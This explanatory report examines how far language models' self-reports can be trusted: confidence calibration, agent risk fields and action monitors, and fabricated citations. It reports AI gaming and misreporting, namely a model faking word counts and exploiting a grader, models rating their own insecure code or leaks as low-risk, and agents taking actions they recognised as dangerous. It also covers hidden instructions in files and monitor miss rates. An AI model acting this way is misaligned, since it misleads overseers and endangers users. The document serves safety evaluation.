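Both methods correct the level of the confidences but leave their order almost unchanged. If a is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order, so it can't improve AUROC, which depends only on order. Isotonic regression can give fields with different confidences the same corrected value, which creates ties and may change AUROC slightly.

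Voss applied these methods to Llama's stated confidence on the Wikipedia tables:

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.518 |
| Platt scaling | 0.029 | 0.216 | 0.518 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.032 | 0.216 | 0.518 |
| Platt scaling with details of the table and question | 0.031 | 0.210 | 0.619 |

After Platt scaling, the model's confidence contains almost no information about individual answers, even though the ECE looks excellent. Llama was right 69% of the time, and stating 69% for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.214. A rule that accepts answers with confidence above 0.9 would have accepted nearly all of them before scaling and would probably accept almost none after it.

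The formula in the last row improves the ranking because it adds information about the size of the table, the types of its columns and the wording of the question. Llama was wrong more often on complicated questions about large tables. A developer could similarly use the length of a document or the type of field.

Recalibration is most useful for a signal that ranks fields well but is poorly calibrated. For Kumar's full classifier, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.199 to 0.034 and lowered the AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.926. Harikrishnan and colleagues choose their signals by how well they rank fields, then recalibrate them.

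The labels should come from the same kind of document that the classifier will check. When Kumar moved the classifier from invoices to receipts, its ECE was 0.237. It fell to 0.025 after a correction fitted to labelled receipts. Kumar calls this result "zero-shot", although that term is for methods that use no examples from the new task.

### Routing 1,000 fields

Suppose a program extracts 1,000 fields and 200 of them are wrong. That share is realistic for difficult sources. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, even models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. The company can afford to have a person check 300 fields, so the developer sets the confidence threshold so that 300 fields fall below it. The program accepts the other 700 automatically.

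The table compares two signals. The weak one has an AUROC of 0.70, about that of token probability in Kumar's test, and the strong one has an AUROC of 0.93, about that of all his signals combined. The calculation assumes that the scores for right and wrong fields follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the reviewer corrects every error.

| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields sent to review | 104 | 172 |
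| Right fields sent to review | 196 | 128 |
| Right fields accepted | 604 | 672 |
| Wrong fields accepted | 96 | 28 |
| Error rate among accepted fields | 13.7% | 4.0% |

Checking 300 fields at random would let 140 errors through. Choosing the 300 with the weak signal would reduce this to 96, and choosing them with the strong signal would reduce it to 28. Recalibrating either signal with Platt scaling would change the developer's threshold, but the same 300 fields would go to review.

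The difference is even larger if the company starts from an error rate it can tolerate. To keep errors among the accepted fields at 5%, the reviewer would have to check about 255 fields with the strong signal and about 920 with the weak one. With the weak signal, automation would save almost no work. (The figure of 920 depends heavily on the assumed curves, because it concerns the few fields with the very highest scores.)

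Measured results for this kind of routing are rare. *VERDI* provides some for a different task, in which a language model judges whether statements or answers are correct. Depending on the type of judgement, its method sent 17% to 23% of the verdicts to a person and caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

Goh and Mueller describe companies that check only 1% to 5% of cases by hand and reliably automate the rest, which is possible only if the extraction is already very accurate. If a person checks 50 of the 1,000 fields in the example, at least 150 errors get through, however good the signal is. In their tests, between 24% and 70% of GPT-5's records contained at least one error, depending on the dataset. Even with a perfect ranking, checking 5% of the records would leave errors in at least 19% of them.

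## Can a model's own risk rating be relied on?

A coding agent might be 99% sure that a delete command is the right next step. If the command would erase the only copy of a company's database, the remaining 1% matters a great deal. Confidence covers only how likely the model is to be right, while a risk rating also has to cover how bad the harm would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

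expected harm = probability of harm × severity of harm

Suppose one command has a 1% chance of destroying a database whose loss would cost $1 million, and another has a 50% chance of breaking something that costs $20 to repair. The expected loss is $10,000 for the first command and $10 for the second, but a rating based on probability alone would rank the second as riskier.

Rating scales for agents often combine probability and severity into one value. The scale in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) runs from 0 for the most dangerous behavior to 3 for the safest, and gives a 1 both for likely mild harm and for possible severe harm. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same labels, and defines "likely" as harm in common cases and "possible" as harm only in fairly rare ones. An agent that will probably send a clumsy email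 can get the same score as one that might, in rare cases, wipe a customer's records.

The example record in *AgentTrust* (2026) has separate fields for risk level and confidence. It also has ratings for five aspects of the risk, including how much data the action could expose and how hard it would be to undo. With a record like this, a developer can require approval for every irreversible action, whatever its overall risk level.

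The right rating also depends on facts outside the action itself. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that change the risk: how harmful the direct result is, how many people or systems it touches, how vulnerable they are, what else depends on them, whether anyone can step in beforehand, and whether the damage can be undone. In one of its examples, an agent schedules a computer to shut down at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original scenario and an intensive-care monitor in the altered one. The command is the same in both, so a model that doesn't know what the computer is for can't rate the risk correctly.

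### The risk field in OpenHands

The coding agent OpenHands uses a risk field to decide whether a person sees an action before it runs. According to its architecture page, OpenHands adds a required field called `security_risk` to the schema of each tool that can change something, such as the one for running commands. The page describes the agent's own model filling in the field as it writes the action, so the rating needs no extra call. The OpenHands security guide, however, mentions a separate model at one point.

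The scale has four levels: LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and UNKNOWN. Under the standard approval policy, the software asks the user before running actions rated HIGH or UNKNOWN and runs the others without asking. The guide describes MEDIUM as "review recommended", so the standard policy skips a review that the guide recommends. Developers can lower the threshold to MEDIUM. They have to switch on both the rating and the approval policy, because the rating alone doesn't stop any actions.

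*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives no figures for how often the risk field is right, and it lists "inconsistent classification" among the field's limitations. The paper compares crash rates over 15 days of real use and tests 14 models on programming and research tasks.

OpenHands no longer has to rely on the model's rating alone. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes two newer checks that compare each action with fixed rules, such as one for catastrophic deletions. If a developer combines the checks, the highest rating counts, so an action the model rates LOW still goes to the user when a rule rates it HIGH. Fixed rules are predictable, but they can't detect an ordinary command that is dangerous only because of where it runs.

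### Recognising a danger and avoiding it

A model can identify an action as dangerous and still take it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this with nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. They had agents attempt 144 tasks in a simulation, where a language model imitated the tools so that no real systems could be damaged. From the resulting records, they chose 328 in which an agent took a risky action, and they built three tests from each.

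In the knowledge test, the model is given a short description of a situation and judges whether the agent's action is risky. In one example, a user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the identification test, the model makes the same judgement from the full record of requests, commands and results. In the conduct test, it takes over just before the risky action and chooses the next step. The last two columns show results for the conduct test with safety instructions in the prompt and with a separate check by the same model.

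| | Danger recognised in description | Danger recognised in full record | Acted safely | With safety instructions | With separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
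| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The nine models averaged 78.2% on recognising the danger in full records and 13.3% on acting safely. The knowledge test is easy, partly because a description like "deleted the files without verifying their importance" already states the mistake.

The identification test has a more serious problem, which is that all 328 records are risky. A model that answered "yes" every time would score 100%, so the test can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model not in the table, scored 85.1% and GPT-4 scored 60.4%, but this may only mean that Llama was more likely to answer "yes" whether or not a record was risky.

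The conduct figures probably understate how safely the models would act in ordinary use, because Tang and colleagues chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, gave no safety instructions, and counted only the highest safety score as a pass. But the models were much better at recognising a danger than at avoiding it, and this gap was no smaller in the more capable models.

In the separate check, the same model reviews each proposed action and sends it back with criticism if it finds a risk. Before the review, another prompt turns the detailed record into a general description. In one case, the reviewer flagged the date range of some financial data when it didn't have this description, but with it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

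The check raised the average pass rate of eight models from 14.0% to 69.3%. Safety instructions alone raised it to 45.3%, so more than half of the gain didn't require a second call. The agents were about as helpful with the check as with the instructions, which suggests that the check didn't work simply by blocking everything.

Shang and colleagues tested 20 models, including leading ones from early 2026 such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading models acted unsafely in only 5% to 7% of cases when the request could be carried out safely. They did so in 27% to 40% of cases when carrying out the request would itself cause harm, so that the model should have stopped, asked or proposed something else. Other general open-weight models acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the actions, including their own. Replacing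 the grader from the tested model's own company with a DeepSeek model changed the share of actions graded safe by at most 2 percentage points. A larger panel of five graders agreed with people on 79% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little, but the gaps reported here are large.

Models generally acted more safely when their written reasoning identified the danger, but even when Llama 3.1 8B spelled out the consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe. Unsafe actions most often followed reasoning that did not identify the danger at all. A risk field would probably not help in those cases, because a model that has not identified a danger has no basis for writing HIGH.

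Removing the chance to review an action before it took effect made a particularly large difference. In 45 of the 86 cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario, it acted unsafely after this change. This matters for a field like the one in OpenHands, because the rating determines whether there is a review. If the model rates an action LOW because it assumes a person will check it first, the software skips that check.

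### When the model rates its own action

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a rating written alongside an action. Ten models rated the same action under different arrangements. In one, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In another, the model produced and rated the action in the same response. In a third, the model gave its rating in answer to a follow-up question.

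In one experiment, researchers hid instructions in program files that led models to write insecure code. They kept only the cases where the code really was insecure, so a lower risk rating was less accurate. The models rated the code as less risky when it appeared as their own work than when it appeared in a new conversation. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve it when it appeared as their own.

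In a simulation where it could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when rating it as its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias came from where the action appeared in the conversation, and letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce it. The effect varied between models and tasks. Its size in long working sessions is unknown because the experiments used short, simple scenarios.

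In OpenHands, the model writes the risk rating as part of the action, which resembles the same-response arrangement. Rating the action in a new conversation should reduce the bias, but it requires another call, which the OpenHands design avoids.

### How many warnings are right?

Even a fairly accurate risk field produces mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The field catches 78% of the dangerous ones, about the rate at which Tang and colleagues' models recognised danger in full records, and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The share of flags that are right is:

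(catch rate × share dangerous) ÷ (catch rate × share dangerous + false-alarm rate × share safe)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the risk field flags 78% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. It then flags 78 dangerous actions and 495 safe ones, so about 14% of its flags are right, and it misses 22 dangerous actions. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 1.5% of the flags would be right at the same rates.

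Both rates are assumptions. The 78% comes from models judging finished records, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that models do worse when rating their own actions as they write them. The 5% may be optimistic too. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods of spotting risky actions by GPT-4o agents, using a test that includes some hostile instructions. The methods flagged 37% to 90% of the safe cases and missed 4% to 48% of the risky ones.

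A check in commercial use has a much lower false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that these can't influence its decision. Including the explanations and the commands' output made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons about the actions it flags.

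Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real commands from its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The table applies the rates from these tests, and those of the best method in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, to the same 10,000 hypothetical actions. The methods were tested on different cases, so the table shows what the rates would mean in practice but doesn't rank the methods.

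| | Assumed risk field | Anthropic, first stage | Anthropic, both stages | Best method on GPT-4o agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 78 | 93 | 83 | 96 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 22 | 7 | 17 | 4 |
| Safe actions flagged | 495 | 842 | 40 | 3,631 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 10% | 68% | 3% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", for example, it is easy to see that deleting shared copies of the code is dangerous, but harder to tell whether the user wanted that. A field with only a risk level doesn't record which judgement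 was wrong.

False alarms can also make people review requests less carefully. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests and warns that they stop paying attention. That rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 86% of the actions flagged by the assumed risk field. But if users accepted 93% of requests regardless of content, they would stop only about 5 of the 78 dangerous actions that the field had flagged.

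Anthropic has since made the classifier the default on four of its plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company recommends it as a replacement for running the agent with no checks, not for careful human review of important systems.

### Training a model to report broken instructions

Training a model to report on its own conduct may make those reports more reliable. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, the researchers send another message asking for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

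During training, a second model grades the confession for honesty and completeness. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model doesn't lower that reward by admitting that it cheated. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence to make it look as if it had complied, but admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong.

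On tests designed to provoke bad conduct, the model broke its instructions and did not report doing so in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unreported could be much higher. It would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

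In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a grader that the model could fool. The model's answers became worse as it learned to exploit the grader, but its confessions became more accurate. Eventually it confessed nearly every time it had broken instructions. OpenAI suggests that an honest account is easier to produce than a convincing false one. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept.

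Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. Training for honesty can't do much about these, and a risk field has the same weakness when the model hasn't detected a danger. A confession also comes after the answer and concerns instructions, not harm, so it can help a developer find out what went wrong but can't replace approval before a dangerous action. Simply adding a "followed instructions" field to a schema also doesn't give the model the training that made OpenAI's confessions informative.

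### Testing a risk field

None of these studies measured how often a field like `security_risk` is right. Tang and colleagues tested whether models recognise danger in finished records, Shang and colleagues graded actions, and Khullar and colleagues measured how ratings shift. All of them studied agents, so their results may not apply to a field that rates a drug combination or a contract clause.

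A developer testing a risk field has to check the actions rated LOW as well as those rated HIGH, because the harmful mistakes are among the LOW ones. In the example with 10,000 actions, the field would let 9,427 through, and 22 of them would be dangerous, so a reviewer would have to check about 430 to expect to find one dangerous action. Adding known dangerous actions to the test would be quicker. These should be actions that the model itself produced in a simulation, with the ratings it gave them at the time, because Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is often weak or absent when a model rates someone else's work.

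## Do the works that models cite exist?

A citation is easier to check than a confidence or risk rating, because an article either exists or doesn't, and public indexes list most articles. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of references from language models and more than 100 million in published papers. Models that can't search often cite works that don't exist. Search seems to make this much rarer, but many references still have wrong details.

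### How a model composes a reference

When the prompt contains no documents and the model can't search, it writes a reference's authors, title, year and DOI one after another, each as a likely continuation of the text so far. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite* that the model combines names and terms that often occur together in a research field. In machine learning, for example, "Vaswani" is a likely author and "NeurIPS", a large conference, is a likely place of publication. The training data contains the reference for a famous paper many times, so the most likely text is usually correct. For an obscure paper, or a claim that no paper supports, the model still generates likely names and a likely title, but they may never have appeared together, and no step checks the combination against a list of real publications.

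The parts of the invented warfarin citation are plausible in this way, and they passed the schema although no such article exists.

The DOI is especially hard to get right because many of its characters are arbitrary. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of eight digits right, it would get all eight right 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Readers can usually still find an article when one word of its title is wrong, but a DOI with one wrong digit leads nowhere or to a different article.

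A reference to a real work can still have wrong details. Software can often correct them by finding the work, but it can't repair a fabricated citation because there is no work to find.

Models rarely give formal references unless asked. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put questions to ten models with and without a request for references, and found no formal citations in the 3,030 replies given without that request. A required citation field amounts to a request for references in every record, even when the model has no suitable source to cite.

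### Fabrication without search

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

Naser's audit covers newer models, but most of them are small or cheap. He asked the models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence, and used software to look up all 69,557 references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

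| Model | References given | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% |

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5. The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as the others, which may have improved their results if they left out their lowest-confidence references.

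Naser calls all the unconfirmed references hallucinated, which overstates the problem. His software scored each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and confirmed those that scored 80 or more. A real title with the wrong authors and the wrong year gets only 60, so it counts as unconfirmed, just as a wholly invented work does. A real title with the right year reaches 80 even if every author is wrong. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of the references. The model found 71 of the 75 that had scored from 65 to 79, and 8 of the 75 that had scored lower.

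Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 13 models and 375,440 references in 40 areas of computer science. They compared only titles, and searched the web for any that the academic indexes didn't contain. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% for the best model to 94.93% for the worst. The two audits used different models, prompts and matching rules, so their figures don't combine into one typical rate, but in both, the rate depended heavily on the model.

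The most capable models may now invent whole works less often. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) report that they tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce a fully fabricated citation and failed every time. Its references instead consistently had extra words, wrong authors or invalid DOIs. The researchers don't say how many times they tried, so this evidence is only anecdotal.

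### Topics with more fabrication

Models fabricate references more often on subjects that probably had fewer references in their training data. Naser summarises a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Naser also cites a test of four models by Mugaanyi and colleagues, in which more than 80% of the references were fabricated when the prompt mentioned lower-income countries.

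Requests for recent work are riskier than requests for classics. Naser reports that 74.1% of references were unconfirmed when he asked for "recent and influential" work, and 55.0% when he asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Both figures are higher than the 41.7% for all references in the audit, so they can't describe the whole set. The finding that models do worse on recent work is more reliable than the exact percentages, because it held for all ten models.

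Agreement between models is a useful sign that a work exists. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. When one model repeated a reference in at least two replies to the same prompt, the reference was real 88.9% of the time. But models are most likely to agree on famous works, so a program that keeps only references that models agree on will drop many real but obscure ones.

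### Fabrication with search

Most large providers now let their models search the web while they answer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses in such answers work. They collected ten systems' answers to 100 research questions and opened every cited address. If an address failed, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they took the page to have existed and gone offline, and if not, they counted the address as fabricated.

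By this rule, the share of addresses that were fabricated ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because the archive doesn't contain every page that ever existed.

Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, had a fabrication rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. However, the study included only two such agents. Google's had the highest rate of all ten systems, 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%, which was lower than most of the ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they couldn't check this.

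They also tested three models on questions from 32 fields and asked for JSON replies with a list of numbered citations. Of the 168,021 web addresses cited, 8.2% didn't work, a figure that includes real pages that had gone offline. The share was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across fields, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude, it reached 17.4% in medicine.

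The same researchers then gave these models a tool called urlhealth, which checks whether an address works and whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. On 435 of the questions, the models could check their citations and replace the bad ones before giving a final answer.

| | Broken addresses without the tool | Broken addresses with the tool | Tool could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
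| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | about 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The last column covers pages that block automated visitors, require payment or return an unclear error. In a sample opened in a real browser, 89% were probably fine. If the other 11% were broken, the share of broken links would rise by about two percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final citations have fabricated addresses, which is inconsistent with the figure of 0.6% for all broken ones. Even so, the improvement is large.

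Part of the improvement may come from citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 addresses per question with the tool, compared with 46.4 in the larger test. The tool also helps only if the model acts on its results. In an early trial, the small GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still didn't work.

None of these studies ran the same model on the same requests with and without search, so we don't know exactly how much search helps. The 3% to 13% range is far below most of the rates without search, but it refers to web addresses rather than published works. Specialised academic search tools seem to do better. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, tested 100 references from such tools and reports that the tools almost never cite invented works, because ordinary code checks each citation. The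 remaining problems were real papers that don't support the claim and minor errors copied from the index.

### Real papers with wrong details

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured the errors models make in the citation details of real papers. BibTeX is a structured format for references, with named fields such as author, title and year, so producing an entry is much like filling in a citation object in JSON. Three models with web search, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, received the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and had to produce the complete entry.

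Overall, 83.6% of the fields were right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. With about eight fields per entry, only about 23% of entries would have been fully correct if the errors were independent. The study found that errors clustered because models sometimes described the wrong paper entirely, getting the authors, title and place of publication wrong together. In other entries, a single field such as the page numbers was wrong.

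Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones. The gap should have been smaller if the models had simply copied each entry from a search result. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search, although very new papers are also harder to find because search engines may not have indexed them yet.

Their correction tool, clibib, fetches the official record from a bibliographic service. The model first writes an entry as usual, then revises it in a separate step using that record. This raised the share of correct fields to 91.5% and of fully correct entries to 78.3%. Revising separately introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and corrected in a single step. The gain may be somewhat inflated because the researchers also used clibib to build much of the answer key,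 so an error in the service's records would count as correct.

### Fabricated references in published papers

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that, among 97.1 million references, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

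The audit software fetched the record for each reference's PubMed identifier, a number that the medical index PubMed gives every article it lists, and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. It then searched four databases for the suspicious references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the software counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four contained it, and its precision was 91%. At that precision, about 360 of the 4,046 references counted as fabricated may be false alarms.

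In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate a much higher total of 146,932 fabricated references added in 2025 across papers in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. Researchers post papers on the first three before peer review, while PubMed Central holds published biomedical papers.

| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from PubMed Central's open-access collection | 2.5 million from four repositories |
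| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier | 111 million, with or without an identifier |
| Counted as fabricated | A work that none of four databases contains | The rise in unmatched titles since late 2022 |
| Result | 4,046 in just over three years | 146,932 in 2025, assuming the trend continued to December |

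The number of repositories explains only part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in three years. That was 0.27% of references, or about one in 370. The *Lancet* audit's rate at the end of 2025 was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly one reference in 7,700.

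The references that the *Lancet* audit excluded likely explain most of the difference. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit left out 23% of all references because they had no PubMed identifier. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's identifier. If about 1.2% of the excluded references were fabricated, the rate for all references would be close to 0.27%.

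Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the total number of fabrications from the increase in unmatched references since ChatGPT. They subtract the earlier rate because typing errors and gaps in the indexes already left some references unmatched. Suppose 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.3% in 2025. With a million references in 2025, the estimate would be 3,000 fabrications, but it wouldn't show which of the 13,000 unmatched references were fabricated. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise the estimate. However, the timing of the increase fits the spread of language models, and papers whose wording suggests AI use had more unmatched references.

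The *Lancet* count is therefore best understood as a minimum from a restricted set of references, and the larger number as a statistical estimate for a wider one. Neither is the error rate of a language model, because people chose most of these references themselves and removed some of the bad ones before publication. Roughly:

fabricated share in papers = share written by a model × share of those fabricated × share that nobody caught

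The share of fabricated references in papers is not enough to work out how often models fabricate them. If models wrote 10% of references, 20% of those were fabricated and authors missed 20% of the fabrications, the share would be 0.4%, about what Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv. It would also be 0.4% if models wrote 4% of references, 10% of those were fabricated and nobody checked them. Some fabricated references also come from paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) or from authors who copied them from earlier papers.

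Smaller studies that checked suspicious references by hand found the same upward trend. Bienz and colleagues found no fabricated or rephrased titles in the references of 2021 papers from four computing conferences. In 2025, they found 38 such titles across 13 of 353 papers, though they couldn't prove that a model had produced them. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of papers from artificial intelligence and security conferences in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% in the previous five years.

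Most fabricated references get through review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also followed bioRxiv papers into journals and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after publication.

### Court filings and arXiv's ban

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of later decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers cases where AI produced hallucinated content, typically fake citations, but doesn't track every fake citation in court filings.

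The database had about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States (Vaquill). Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

The total keeps growing, but new cases may be appearing more slowly. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research in which the number of such cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the database either.

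Checking that a case exists would catch only about half of the errors in these filings. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were cases that don't exist, 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

Since May 2026, authors who submit a paper to arXiv with unchecked output from a language model risk a one-year ban. Examples of such output include hallucinated references and a note from the model to fill in the real numbers. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (CERN Courier, 2026). arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. After the ban, some authors must get their work through peer review elsewhere before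 submitting it to arXiv, a restriction that typically ends after three such papers.

Sigurðsson presents the ban as enforcement of existing rules. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcome the ban but warn that it may be impossible to police at scale. The high threshold makes sense because software often fails to find references that exist.

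### What a lookup can establish

Crossref is a registry where publishers record the DOI, title, authors and date of their works. A program can search Crossref for the DOI given in a citation field, and for the title if that fails.

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| The DOI leads to a work with the same title, authors and year | The work exists, though it may not support the answer |
| The DOI leads to a different work | The DOI is wrong, and the cited work may or may not exist |
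| The DOI leads nowhere, but the title and authors match a record | The work exists and the DOI is wrong |
| Neither the DOI nor the title leads to a match | The work is fabricated or missing from the index |

A failed search by itself is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. Crossref doesn't contain most court judgments, for example, and any index can lack older books, reports, small journals and very recent papers. Xu and colleagues' software searched several sources and still flagged 2,530 references in published papers. Sixteen people spent about a month checking them and found that 739 were invalid and the other 71% were false alarms.

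A match can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues accepted a title if it was more than 90% similar to one in an index. The usual formula counts how many characters have to change:

similarity = 1 − (characters inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ length of the longer title)

Suppose a real article is titled "Long-term ibuprofen use in patients on warfarin", and an invented citation begins with "Short-term" instead. The titles describe different studies, but they differ by only four characters out of 48, so the similarity is 0.92 and the software would accept the match. A stricter threshold would reject it, but would also reject more real references with typing errors. It is usually better to compare the authors and year as well.

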